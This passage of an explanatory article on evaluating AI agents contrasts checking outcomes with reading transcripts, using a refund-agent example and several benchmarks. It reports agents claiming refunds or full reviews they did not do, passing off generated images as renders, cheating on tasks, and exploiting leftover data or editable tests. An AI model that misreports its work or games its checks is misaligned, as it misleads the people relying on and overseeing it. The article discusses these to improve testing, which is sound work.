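# Testing AI agents by their results, and when to inspect how they got there

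## What an agent run leaves behind, and two ways to test it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. A tool is any function, such as a database query, a web search or a payment, that the model can trigger by writing a structured request. The software, which developers call a harness or scaffold, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the model writes a closing message. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out in its engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

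Testing an agent means giving it jobs and deciding whether it did them. The tester can check only what exists once the agent has finished, or can also read the record of what it did along the way. Reading a record takes much longer than checking a result, and a big test can produce thousands of records, so testers are strongly tempted to check only the results, which is safer for some tasks than for others.

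### One refund, step by step

In an imaginary online shop, a support agent handles refunds. The agent has four tools and must follow three rules: confirm who the customer is before opening an order, refund only within 30 days of delivery, and send money back only to the card used for the purchase. One run goes like this.

1. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 leaks and that she wants her $60 back.
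2. The agent asks for her email address and postcode and passes them to `verify_customer`, which replies that they match the account.
3. It calls `get_order`. The reply gives the price ($60), the delivery date (nine days ago) and the card that paid.
4. It calls `get_policy` and receives the text of the 30-day rule. The model's visible reasoning notes that nine days is inside the limit.
5. It calls `issue_refund` with the order number, the amount and the card. The payment system adds a row to the shop's refunds table.
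6. It writes a closing message: your refund is issued, and the money should arrive within five days.

In a test, a second language model usually plays the customer, and the agent works on a copy of the shop's database. The tester prepares a *task*, or test case, which consists of an input (the customer's complaint, plus the details she will give if the agent asks), a starting environment (a database where order 4417 arrived nine days ago and has no refund yet) and criteria for passing. For the kettle, a run passes if the refunds table ends up with exactly one new row, a $60 refund for order 4417 to the original card, and no other order has changed.

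One attempt at a task is a *trial*, or run. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same task can pass in one trial and fail in the next. Testers therefore repeat each task. The shop has 40 tasks and runs each 5 times. Of the 200 runs, 184 pass, which gives a *pass rate* of 92%.

A *grader* decides whether a run passes or fails. For the refund, it can be a few lines of code that query the refunds table after the run. Code is fast and cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject a good result in a form its programmer did not foresee. It is not much use for judging whether the closing message explained the refund clearly. For that, the shop would more likely use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades the message against written criteria. Its verdicts on the same message can vary, so Anthropic advises checking them closely against those of human experts.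 A person can also do the grading, slowly and at some expense.

One task can have several graders. In an example from Anthropic, a support agent has to refund a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. It also checks that the agent called the tools to verify identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. An LLM judge rates empathy and clarity. Together, the graders check both what the agent achieved and how it got there, which require different evidence.

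The *trajectory* is the full sequence of messages, tool calls, tool replies and any visible reasoning, from the complaint to the closing message. The *transcript*, also called a log or trace, is the stored record of the trajectory. Software sometimes fails to store a step that the agent took, so the transcript can be missing part of the trajectory. Many writers, including Anthropic, use the two words interchangeably, which is usually harmless.

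The *outcome* of a trial is the agent's final answer and the final state of the environment. A customer who asks how long she has to return a kettle needs only the answer, but one who wants her money back needs the agent to record a refund in the database.

### "Your refund is issued"

That row appears only if the call to `issue_refund` succeeds, but the model can write the closing message either way. If the payment system had timed out at step 5 and returned an error, the model could still have written the same message, and the customer would have noticed nothing for five days. Anthropic illustrates the distinction with a flight booking. An agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

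Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Code scores each run by comparing the final state of the environment with the state the task called for. Advani sorted the 1,730 runs that failed this comparison by their closing messages, and counted a run as a "false success" if its message asserted completion without hinting at a problem. False successes made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail. One airline agent announced a $686 refund to the customer's card, but the database had no record of it.

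Those are shares of failures. Across all runs, including successful ones, roughly one in ten was a false success in both the airline and the retail tasks. The labels are approximate, since a text-matching rule assigned them and human readers agreed with it on 91.5% of a sample of 200. The rule could also label a run a false success when it made the promised change but got some other required detail wrong. Even allowing generously for such cases, a business that trusted closing messages would be misinformed quite regularly. In the telecom tasks, false successes were only 3% of failures. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the state of things independently, which may explain the lower share, but Advani offers this only as a hypothesis because the benchmark has just one domain of that kind.

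The refund agent's grader therefore has to query the refunds table. A grader that searched the closing message for "refund is issued" would pass every run in which the agent wrote that without issuing the refund.

An agent can do real work without producing the result it was asked for. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." It was supposed to update a pull request, the proposal through which a project accepts new code. But it had created its branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a different branch in the contributor's own copy. Checking the pull request would have shown that it was unchanged.

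A closing message can also make claims about how the agent did the work, which no database row can confirm. If the refund agent says it checked the customer's identity, the refunds table won't show whether it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how far such claims can be trusted. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then used the tool calls to determine which files had reached the model. A file counted if even one distinctive line had reached it. In 67.9% of runs, at least one file had not, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The researchers needed transcripts to find this, and had to assemble them first because the programs kept the work of subagents (helpers to which an agent hands part of a job)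 in separate records.

### Black box, glass box and the model's weights

In *black-box testing*, the tester judges a trial by its outcome alone, while in *glass-box inspection* the tester also judges its trajectory. For the kettle refund, each method gives the tester access to the following.

| Part of the run | Black-box testing | Glass-box inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Closing message | Yes | Yes |
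| New row in the refunds table | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to other orders | Yes | Yes |
| Identity check, and whether it came before the order lookup | No | Yes |
| Delivery date and policy text that the agent retrieved | No | Yes |
| Visible reasoning about the 30-day limit | No | Yes |
| The model's weights and activations | No | No |

The last row is there because the vocabulary is confusing. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and activations are the values the model computes from them as it runs. Studying these is a separate discipline from glass-box inspection of agents, which examines only what the agent wrote and did.

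In software engineering, where the terms come from, black-box testing means checking a program against its specification without looking at the code. White-box testing, also called glass-box testing, means using the code to design the tests, for instance by choosing inputs that exercise a particular path through it. People who audit AI models apply the same distinction to the model's internals. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), black-box access lets an auditor query a system and observe its outputs, while white-box access also covers inner workings such as weights and activations.

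An agent's transcript fits neither category well, and writers have classified it differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists tool-call traces under "grey-box" access, which is what a company has when it deploys somebody else's model and holds the logs but not the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the model's internals, and its black-box level sometimes includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. So a "black-box" evaluation in an audit report may well have involved somebody reading the model's reasoning, which the agent-testing sense of the term rules out.

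### Results first, then the trajectory

*Agent Quality*, a Google white paper by Subasioglu, Bulmus and Bakkali (November 2025), explains the agent-testing sense. It was part of a five-day course on agents that Google ran with Kaggle, its data-science platform. The course drew more than 1.5 million learners, and its white papers together had 2 million views, according to *Inside Kaggle's AI Agents intensive course with Google* (Flynn and Nawalgaria, 2025), so many people who build agents have presumably seen the paper's advice.

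The advice is to work from the outside in, starting with whether the agent achieved what the user wanted. The tester measures this with a task success rate, user ratings, or, where the job has a countable goal, a completeness score. When an agent produces a flawed result or gives up, the tester opens the trajectory to find out why. Perhaps the plan made no sense, or the agent called the wrong tool, or it received an error message and carried on as though the call had worked. In the shop's case, somebody reads the trajectories of the 16 failed runs but not those of the 184 that passed.

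This approach saves work, but two statements in the white paper are in tension. Subasioglu and colleagues write of the results stage, "If the agent scores 100% at this stage, our work may be done." A few pages earlier, they divide agent quality into four pillars (effectiveness, efficiency, robustness and safety) and conclude that "you cannot measure any of these pillars if you only see the final answer".

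The word "any" probably goes too far. The white paper describes effectiveness as the ultimate "black-box" question and says the trajectory is needed for the other pillars: a tester has to count steps to measure efficiency, know which call failed to diagnose a robustness problem, and see the agent's reasoning to verify safety. On a narrower reading, a perfect score shows only that the agent reached the goal. That reading makes the second statement easier to defend but weakens the first, because the white paper also calls safety a "non-negotiable gate", and a score of 100% doesn't show that the agent has passed it. The outside-in order has a related weakness, since the tester looks at the trajectory only after a failure. If the refund agent had skipped the identity check at step 2, the same row would have appeared in the refunds table, the run would have passed, and nobody would have had a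 reason to read the trajectory.

*Lesson 9* of software engineer Addy Osmani's online course on building agents has the same four pillars and the same outside-in order, and adds a rule for when to stop. Osmani writes that black-box testing is enough if an agent produces "clear, verifiable outputs where there is one right answer". When an agent retrieves facts or carries out well-defined actions, end-to-end testing "covers most of what you need". In one sample test, the agent must cancel an order, and it passes if the order's status has changed and the customer has a confirmation.

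Osmani is not wholly consistent about this either. Further down, the lesson lists "only checking the final output" as a common mistake, because an agent that reaches the right answer by a wrong process may just have been lucky, and it recommends evaluating trajectories alongside outputs every time. "Most of what you need" is also a hedge. Still, a busy team is likely to remember the plain rule that checking the result is enough when a task has one verifiable right answer. The refund agent seems to fit that rule well. The kettle has one correct refund, of one amount, to one card, and a short database query can confirm it. If the rule holds, the shop can accept its 184 passes without reading any transcripts.

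## Which tasks can be judged by their result alone

The shop needs to know more than whether each task has one right answer before it leaves 184 transcripts unread. Four questions are usually enough to decide whether a task can be judged by its result alone.

1. Would two experts, working separately, agree on whether a given result is correct?
2. Does passing the check guarantee that the agent met the goal, or only suggest it?
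3. Does the agent have duties along the way that leave no trace in the outcome?
4. Could the agent reach the result in the test by a route that is closed in real use?

A task can be judged by its result alone if experts would agree on whether the result is correct, passing the test guarantees that the goal was met, the result shows whether the agent met every requirement, and the agent can't pass by taking a shortcut. If any of these conditions fails, the evaluation needs to be fixed, though the fix isn't always to read transcripts.

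Anthropic considers a task good if experts would agree on whether the agent passed, and says the experts should be able to pass it themselves. When experts would disagree, reading the transcript rarely helps. Suppose the shop's policy allows a goodwill credit "where appropriate" after a late delivery. One manager would give $10 and another nothing, and both could read every step the agent took without changing their minds. The shop has to decide when a credit is appropriate before it can test anyone on the policy.

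A clear check can also be too weak. One sample test in *Lesson 9* asks the agent for the refund policy and passes any reply that includes the 30-day window and the need for a receipt. A reply that also invented a promise of free return shipping would pass. The usual fix is a better check, such as the kind that WebArena, a benchmark of web browser tasks, uses for tasks that change data. According to Anthropic, its graders confirm in the site's back end that an order exists, since a confirmation page can appear without one.

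Hidden duties are harder to judge by the result. The refunds table shows more about some of the refund agent's three rules than others. The new row records the card, so a refund to the wrong card fails the test. The tester set the delivery date at nine days ago, so a refund for the kettle is within the 30-day limit whether or not the agent checked the date. But the row is the same whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity before the refund, after it or never.

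The shop could add a task in which the caller gives the wrong postcode. An agent that never checks identity would refund a stranger, and the row would show the error. Such tasks are worth having, but an agent that checks only callers who sound suspicious could pass both this task and the original. The shop can either read the trajectory to see whether the agent made the check, or change the software so that `get_order` cannot open an order until `verify_customer` has returned a match. After that change, the agent cannot skip the check, and the tester only needs to test that the restriction works.

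The last question is whether the test environment allows actions that the real system would block. Suppose the shop's test copy lets the agent write directly to the refunds table, but the live payment system would refuse. An agent that inserts the row itself would pass the test, though in real use no money would move. Agents look for such openings. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the evaluation nonprofit METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. The tester can close an opening only if someone has noticed it.

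### One right answer, and duties that leave no trace

Osmani's rule about tasks with one verifiable right answer addresses the first two questions but not the third. Even when a task has a clear answer, checking the result may miss problems in how the agent reached it.

| | Every duty shows in the result | Some duty leaves no trace |
|---|---|---|
| One right result | Find the factors of a number | Cancel an order, after confirming who is asking |
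| Many good results | Design a ring from a client's brief | Write a market report using only sources the agent has read |

Cancelling an order, one of the sample tests in *Lesson 9*, has a single right end state, but if the shop requires agents to verify the customer's identity, a tester can't tell from that end state whether the agent did so. A ring design can be judged by its result alone, even though no two jewellers would draw the same ring. They can tell from the drawings and the 3D model whether a client would accept them, without knowing the order in which the designer worked.

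Osmani's rule sorts tasks by row, but whether the tester needs a transcript depends mostly on the column. The row determines what sort of grader the tester needs. Code can often grade a task with one right result, but a task with many requires someone's judgement, and two competent people may disagree on the verdict.

### Results that prove themselves

Black-box testing works best when the result can be verified on its own. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1, a 21-digit number, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can confirm them in an afternoon by multiplying them by hand. If an agent returned those two numbers, a tester could check them without an answer key, an expert, or any knowledge of how the agent found them.

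The check must still match the task. If the task asks for *prime* factors, multiplying the factors is not enough, since 8 × 15 equals 120 but neither 8 nor 15 is prime. The tester must also confirm that each factor is prime, which a computer can do quickly for numbers of this size.

Mathematical proofs can have the same property if they are written in a form that a computer can check. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, reviewers found a gap in it, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the gap the following year. Few people could have judged that argument. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models formalised the proof in 30 hours, which means they rewrote it in a language in which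 every inference is explicit. In Lean, a widely used language of this kind, a small program called the kernel checks each inference. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, so nobody has to trust the author, whether human or AI.

Lean confirms only that the theorem *as written in the file* follows from the axioms, so a person still has to read the statement. If the author forgets the word "positive" in Fermat's theorem, the statement becomes false, because 0<sup>3</sup> + 1<sup>3</sup> = 1<sup>3</sup>. If the author accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, the theorem becomes trivially provable and worthless. Lean's `sorry` keyword also lets an author leave a step unproved, and the file still compiles, with a warning. A careful tester has Lean list the axioms behind the theorem, which reveals unproved steps and any extra axioms. Reading the statement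 and this list takes much less work than reading the proof.

Computer scientists had worked out the general idea well before there were AI agents. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer, 2011) describes programs that return an answer for every input, along with a certificate (or witness) showing that the answer is correct. A separate checker takes the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts or rejects the answer. The checker should be simple enough that people can be sure it works correctly, even if the program that found the answer is large and full of bugs.

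For example, a host might have a list of which guests are enemies and ask a program whether the guests can be divided between two rooms so that no enemies share a room. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the division itself, and the host checks that each pair of enemies is separated. If the answer is no, the certificate can be a ring of an odd number of guests in which each person is an enemy of the next. The host would have to alternate rooms around the ring, which would put the last guest in the same room as the first, who is an enemy, so no division is possible. For this problem, one of these two certificates always exists.

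Most agent tasks are harder to judge by their result, and often only a positive answer can be checked directly. If an agent reports a $280 flight to Lisbon, the tester can look it up. If it reports that no flight under $300 exists, the tester has to repeat the whole search or read the transcript to see which airlines and dates the agent tried. Such negative answers are common in practical work ("no other customer is affected", "no earlier patent covers this"), and testers can easily miss the problem because the question has one right answer.

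A certificate also verifies only the output, not the agent's conduct. A factorisation can be correct even if the agent ran up a $9,000 computing bill against instructions or used somebody else's machines without permission. Nor does a certificate prove ability. If the tester left the factors in a file on the test machine, the agent could copy them, and they would still multiply to the original number. Someone who needed the factors could use them, but the tester would not have learned whether the agent can factor numbers.

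### How a tester knows the right output

Software testers call any way of determining the right output an *oracle*, and the difficulty of finding one is the *test oracle problem*. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) pointed out that some programs have no practical oracle. People often write a program because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare its output with. One remedy was to have a second team independently write a program for the same job and compare the outputs. Disagreement shows that at least one program is wrong, though agreement may only mean that both teams made the same mistake.

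The refund shop avoids the problem because its tester wrote the starting database, decided that order 4417 arrived nine days ago, and so knows what the final row must be. Another common oracle is a stored answer. Anthropic mentions BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts on the open web, as designed to be hard to solve and easy to verify. This verification is weaker than checking factors by multiplying them, because it compares the agent's answer with one that somebody wrote down earlier, which can be wrong or out of date.

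When there is no stored answer, a tester can sometimes check whether two answers are consistent with each other. Suppose an agent reports that the cheapest flight to Lisbon costs $310. The tester asks again, on the same data, for non-stop flights only. If the agent now reports $290, at least one of the answers is wrong, because adding a condition cannot make the cheapest option cheaper. The tester can find this error without knowing the true price. But two consistent answers can both be wrong, so passing this kind of test only suggests that the answers are right.

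When none of this is available, a person has to act as the oracle. This is the case for most design, writing and professional work, so whether the result alone is enough to judge it again depends on whether two experts would agree.

### Many good answers: the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) is probably the clearest demonstration that people can judge open-ended work by its product. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production, product design and data analysis. Most came from Upwork freelancers who sold samples of their past work. Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours.

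The agent gets the brief and the input files. Human evaluators then compare its deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's does. They work from the brief and the files, not from a record of the agent's steps. Three evaluators judge each deliverable independently and justify their decisions in writing, and the majority decides. A judgement takes 11.4 minutes on average. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

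The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence for answering yes to the question about experts than it seems. The best agent in the original study had an automation rate of 2.5%, and evaluators easily agree when almost every project is bad. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

In the same study, evaluators also compared the deliverables of two agents and chose the first, the second or neither. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases. So evaluators do seem to see the same things in these files, though they agree much less about which of two flawed deliverables is better than about whether a client would reject both. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on acceptance to fall as agents' work became more complex, and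 suggested countering this with more experienced evaluators and more time.

Agents have since moved well off the floor.

| When reported | Highest automation rate | Agent's model or product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Digital Matters' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists the November figure, which comes from Anthropic, alongside 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The mid-2026 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Not all of that rise was due to the model. The agents worked on a full desktop with over 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. At an automation rate of 41%, random verdicts would agree only about half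 the time, so a new measurement of agreement would be far more informative than the original one.

In one of the mid-2026 projects, the brief asked for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. The agent running GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture made with an image generator, along with a misshapen 3D model that had no surface textures. An evaluator who opened the 3D file could see that the picture was not a render of it. This was more or less deception about the process, but an evaluator could catch it without a transcript because the evidence was in the deliverables. If the client had asked only for the picture, an evaluator could not have detected the deception from the files.

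The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with a judge, an agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. It set the judge's threshold to match the human acceptance rate of 3.3% on four earlier agents. On two newer agents, the judge accepted far more work than the human evaluators did.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
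|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it was somewhat useful for tracking progress. The center attributes the judge's errors to the difficulty of inspecting a 3D project, which requires operating 3D software competently. AI judges are weak at this in the same way as the AI workers. A task can therefore be suited to judgement by its result but unsuited to grading by an AI judge.

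The choice of projects also made it easier to judge them by their results. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with the client (such as tutoring), work done in a team (such as project management), and jobs whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking). These exclusions are reasonable for a benchmark, but they remove much of the work where clients pay partly for how it is done. The index therefore shows that experts can judge many open-ended tasks by the product, but not that they can judge remote work in general that way.

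### Rubrics and comparisons

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria, each of which a grader marks separately. Rubrics are attractive because they break one big judgement into small ones that people can check and argue about. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each project but gave them up because a deliverable, particularly in design work, could satisfy the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. For example, a logo can have the right colours, text and dimensions and still not be good enough for any client to pay for.

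Rubrics and head-to-head comparisons can even rank two agents differently. AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, scores agents both ways. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 meets the written requirements more often than Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher when graders compare the two directly, 1,800 points to 1,785. That gap is too small to rely on much, but it illustrates why meeting more of the requirements shouldn't be taken to mean that an agent is better.

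An average rubric score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model can take over about two thirds of a job. The average includes partial credit, and the missing third may be what makes the work usable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubrics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) describes a follow-up with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

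A sensible compromise is to use the rubric to find what is wrong with a piece of work, and to compare the work directly with a professional's to decide whether it is good enough. If the two methods repeatedly give conflicting results, the rubric probably lacks a criterion that experts apply but haven't written down.

None of these methods requires the trajectory, because experts judge what the agent delivered, whether they mark items on a list or compare two files.

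### Research reports and advice

A research report resembles a design brief because many different reports would be good and experts can read them. Some questions within a report are easier to check. If the task is to find a company's third-quarter revenue, code can compare the figure with the published one. For open-ended reports, Anthropic warns that experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive and that the right answer changes as the sources change. It suggests combining three kinds of check, which differ in how much of the run the grader needs to see.

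Coverage is the easiest quality of a report to judge by the result alone. The tester lists the facts a good report must include and checks whether they are there. A report on the kettle market fails if it never mentions the biggest manufacturer, and the tester doesn't need to know why the agent left it out.

A grader can start checking source quality from the report's references, which show what the agent chose to cite. But Anthropic wants the check to confirm that the sources consulted are authoritative and not simply the first ones retrieved. To judge that, the grader also has to see the search results the agent passed over, which the references don't include.

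Groundedness means that retrieved sources support the claims, and it is easy to overlook that testing it can require the trajectory. A grader can check whether a cited page supports a sentence using only the report and the page, but also needs the tool replies to check whether the agent based the sentence on that page. An agent can write a sentence from what its model learned in training and find a matching link afterwards, or cite a paper after seeing only a two-line search excerpt. In both cases, the source may still support the claim when the grader opens it.

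For a good deal of everyday research, checking the citations seems to be enough. If the claim is true and the source supports it, the reader has what she wanted, however the agent found it. But sometimes the reader is relying on the search itself. A buyer who commissions a report on a company wants any statement that no lawsuits are pending to rest on a search of the court records. The sentence "we found no pending lawsuits" has no source to open, and if the agent never searched the records, it could still be true by luck.

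In the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, most of the reports on incomplete reviews gave a grader no reason to doubt them, and only the tool calls exposed the gaps. Those gaps could be counted because the agent had a given set of files to review. On the open web, nobody has a complete list of what the agent should have read, so the transcript shows where it looked but can't by itself show that it missed nothing important.

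The same distinction applies in customer service. In Anthropic's refund example, the LLM judge checks, among other things, that the agent's response is based on the results of the policy-lookup tool. While the shop's refund limit stays at 30 days, an agent that reads the policy and one that remembers it give identical answers. If the shop shortens the limit to 14 days, only the agent that reads the policy gets it right. A tester can tell the two agents apart from results alone by changing the policy in some test environments, which often takes less work than reading transcripts and gives stronger evidence.

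Advice adds another difficulty, because the outcome that matters may be years away. For example, nobody can yet tell whether a customer who has just taken a fixed-rate mortgage made the right choice. Experts can judge whether the recommendation suited her circumstances, provided the agent found out what they were, which happens in the conversation before the final answer. Here too, a tester can design the task so that the result shows whether the agent asked. Suppose a simulated patient is allergic to penicillin in one version of a task but not in the other, and mentions the allergy only if asked. The right treatment differs between the versions, so an agent that always recommends the same drug will fail one of them. Over repeated trials, only an agent that asks will reliably pass both. Where experts would disagree about the recommendation even with all the facts, neither the result nor the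 transcript will settle whether it was right. The most a tester can check then is whether the agent got the facts right, mentioned the serious risks and stayed within its remit.

### Eight tasks, sorted

The verdicts below assume that the tester has closed any shortcuts in the environment, except where the table mentions one.

| Task | Is the result enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find two factors of a large number | Yes | Multiplication proves the answer |
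| Formalise a known theorem | Yes, once a person has read the formal statement | The proof checker covers every inference but not whether the statement is the intended one |
| Tell a customer when the shop closes today | Yes | There is one right time, and the agent has no other duty |
| Refund the kettle | No | The refund row is the same with or without the identity check |
| Fix a bug so that the project's tests pass | Not with those tests alone | The tests cover only some behaviour, and an agent that can edit them can make them pass |
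| Design a ring from a client's brief | Yes, with human experts who open every file | Many designs would be good, but the quality is in the deliverable |
| Report that no supplier sells a part for under $300 | No, unless the tester repeats the search | A negative finding leaves nothing to look up |
| Write a market report with sources | Partly | The report shows coverage and whether the citations hold up; only the trajectory shows what the agent read |

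Osmani's rule works for the closing-time and factoring examples. It also holds despite the warning in *Lesson 9* about agents that are right by luck. A lucky answer is still correct, though it is a reason to doubt the agent's next run. More trials with varied inputs, such as asking for the closing time on a Sunday and on a public holiday, will usually expose the luck.

The rule is too strict about the ring, which has no single right answer but which experts can judge well from the files. It is also too lenient about the supplier search, which has one right answer that is hard to confirm. Its most serious flaw is that it extends from looking up facts to carrying out "well-defined actions". Businesses attach rules about permission, order and identity to actions, and a well-defined end state doesn't show whether the agent followed them. For the refund agent, the 184 passes show that the refunds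 table ended up correct in 184 runs, but not how often the agent had checked whose money it was sending back.

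## Writing test cases and pass criteria

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to show in a small set. A mature agent needs more tasks, and harder ones, because each change has a smaller effect. *Lesson 9* suggests 50 to 100. The shop has 40, which is reasonable for a young agent.

Past failures are the best source of tasks. The shop can turn complaints from its bug tracker and support inbox into tasks, starting with those that hurt customers most. If the agent once refunded a whole order when the customer had returned only one of two mugs, that conversation becomes a task. Before launch there are no complaints, but the developers probably try the same few conversations by hand before each release, and they can turn those into tasks. Anthropic warns that writing tasks gets harder the longer a team waits,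 because the team then has to guess from a live system how it was meant to behave.

*Lesson 9* also recommends that at least 30% of tasks cover edge cases, errors and hostile inputs. For the refund agent, these might include a customer who swaps two digits of the order number or a payment system that times out.

### Cases where the agent should refuse

If every task ended in a refund, an agent that refunded everybody could get a perfect score. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested web search in Claude. Tests that only check whether an agent searches when it should can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. So the team wrote some queries that need a search, such as asking for the weather, and some that don't, such as asking who founded Apple.

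Suppose 30 of the shop's 40 tasks call for a refund and 10 don't. In one of the 10, the kettle arrived 41 days ago. In another, the caller gives the wrong postcode, and in a third, the shop has already refunded the order. You can easily write such a task by copying a refund task and changing one fact, such as the delivery date, as with the two versions of the penicillin task.

### Instructions that leave no room for argument

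As with the goodwill credit, the shop has to decide what the rule is before it can test the agent on a kettle that arrived exactly 30 days ago. The policy text that the agent reads must state whether the day of delivery counts.

An agent can do good work and still fail a test because the instructions were vague. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of technical jobs, such as compiling software, that agents do by typing commands. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, a set of tests and a sample solution. Anthropic describes a flaw that an audit of the benchmark found. If the instruction asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one folder, an agent can write a correct script, save it in a different but sensible place, and fail. The task's writer can fix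 this by naming the folder in the instruction.

The shop could easily make the same mistake. If its grader requires the refund's reason field to contain "defective", but agents can't see a list of the permitted reasons, an agent that enters "leaking" will fail.

### A reference solution and a clean start

A reference solution is a known way to do the task that passes every grader. For the kettle, the author can write a short script that calls the four tools with the right arguments and writes a suitable closing message, then run the grader on the result. If the script fails, the task or the grader is broken. For example, the author may have forgotten to attach a card to the order, making a refund impossible. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) ran this check on all 555 customer-service and sales tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, starting each from a fresh environment.

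A reference solution shows that one solution passes, but the grader may still reject other good ones. Anthropic says that with current models, a 0% pass rate over many trials usually means the task is broken.

Every trial should start from a fresh copy of the environment. If the second kettle trial used the database left by the first, order 4417 would already have a refund, and an agent that correctly declined to issue another would fail. Leftover data can also help an agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a record of changes to files, from earlier trials. The clock should also be reset for each trial, because if the test uses today's date, a kettle that arrived nine days ago will be outside the refund period within a month.

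### Kinds of outcome check

A check can produce a *false fail*, which rejects an agent that did the task acceptably, or a *false pass*, which accepts one that didn't really do it. Each common kind of check has its own typical false fails and false passes.

| Check | Typical false fail | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | The key is "60" and the agent writes "$60.00" | The agent guesses a short answer |
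| Fuzzy or partial text match | The agent words a correct answer in an unexpected way | "I can't refund the $60" contains "$60" |
| Unit tests | A test demands a detail that the instructions leave open | No test covers the case that is still broken |
| Database state | Two end states are acceptable, but the grader accepts only one | The agent does damage in a table that the grader doesn't compare |
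| LLM judge on the output | The judge misreads a correct but unusual answer | The judge accepts a fluent wrong answer |

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a checklist from errors like these and applied it to ten well-known benchmarks. In one of their examples, an agent tried to fix a bug in Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, which mishandled missing values when fitting a curve. The unit test, a small program that runs a piece of code and checks what it does, covered only data in which the x and y values were missing together. The agent's fix passed, although it raised an error whenever the number of missing values differed between x and y.

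In WebArena, an LLM judge accepted a wrong answer to a question about how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer was 63 minutes, but the agent reported a 45-minute walk and an 8-minute drive, which total 53. Code that compared the totals would have caught the error, so it is sensible to let code check whatever it can and leave only the rest to a judge. Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each criterion and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence.

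### SWE-bench: tests that must start passing, and tests that must not break

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) produced coding tasks in bulk from work that programmers had already done. It started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem and that changed the project's tests.

1. They restored the project to its state before the fix.
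2. They added the tests from the pull request, ran them and recorded which failed.
3. They applied the programmer's fix and ran the tests again.

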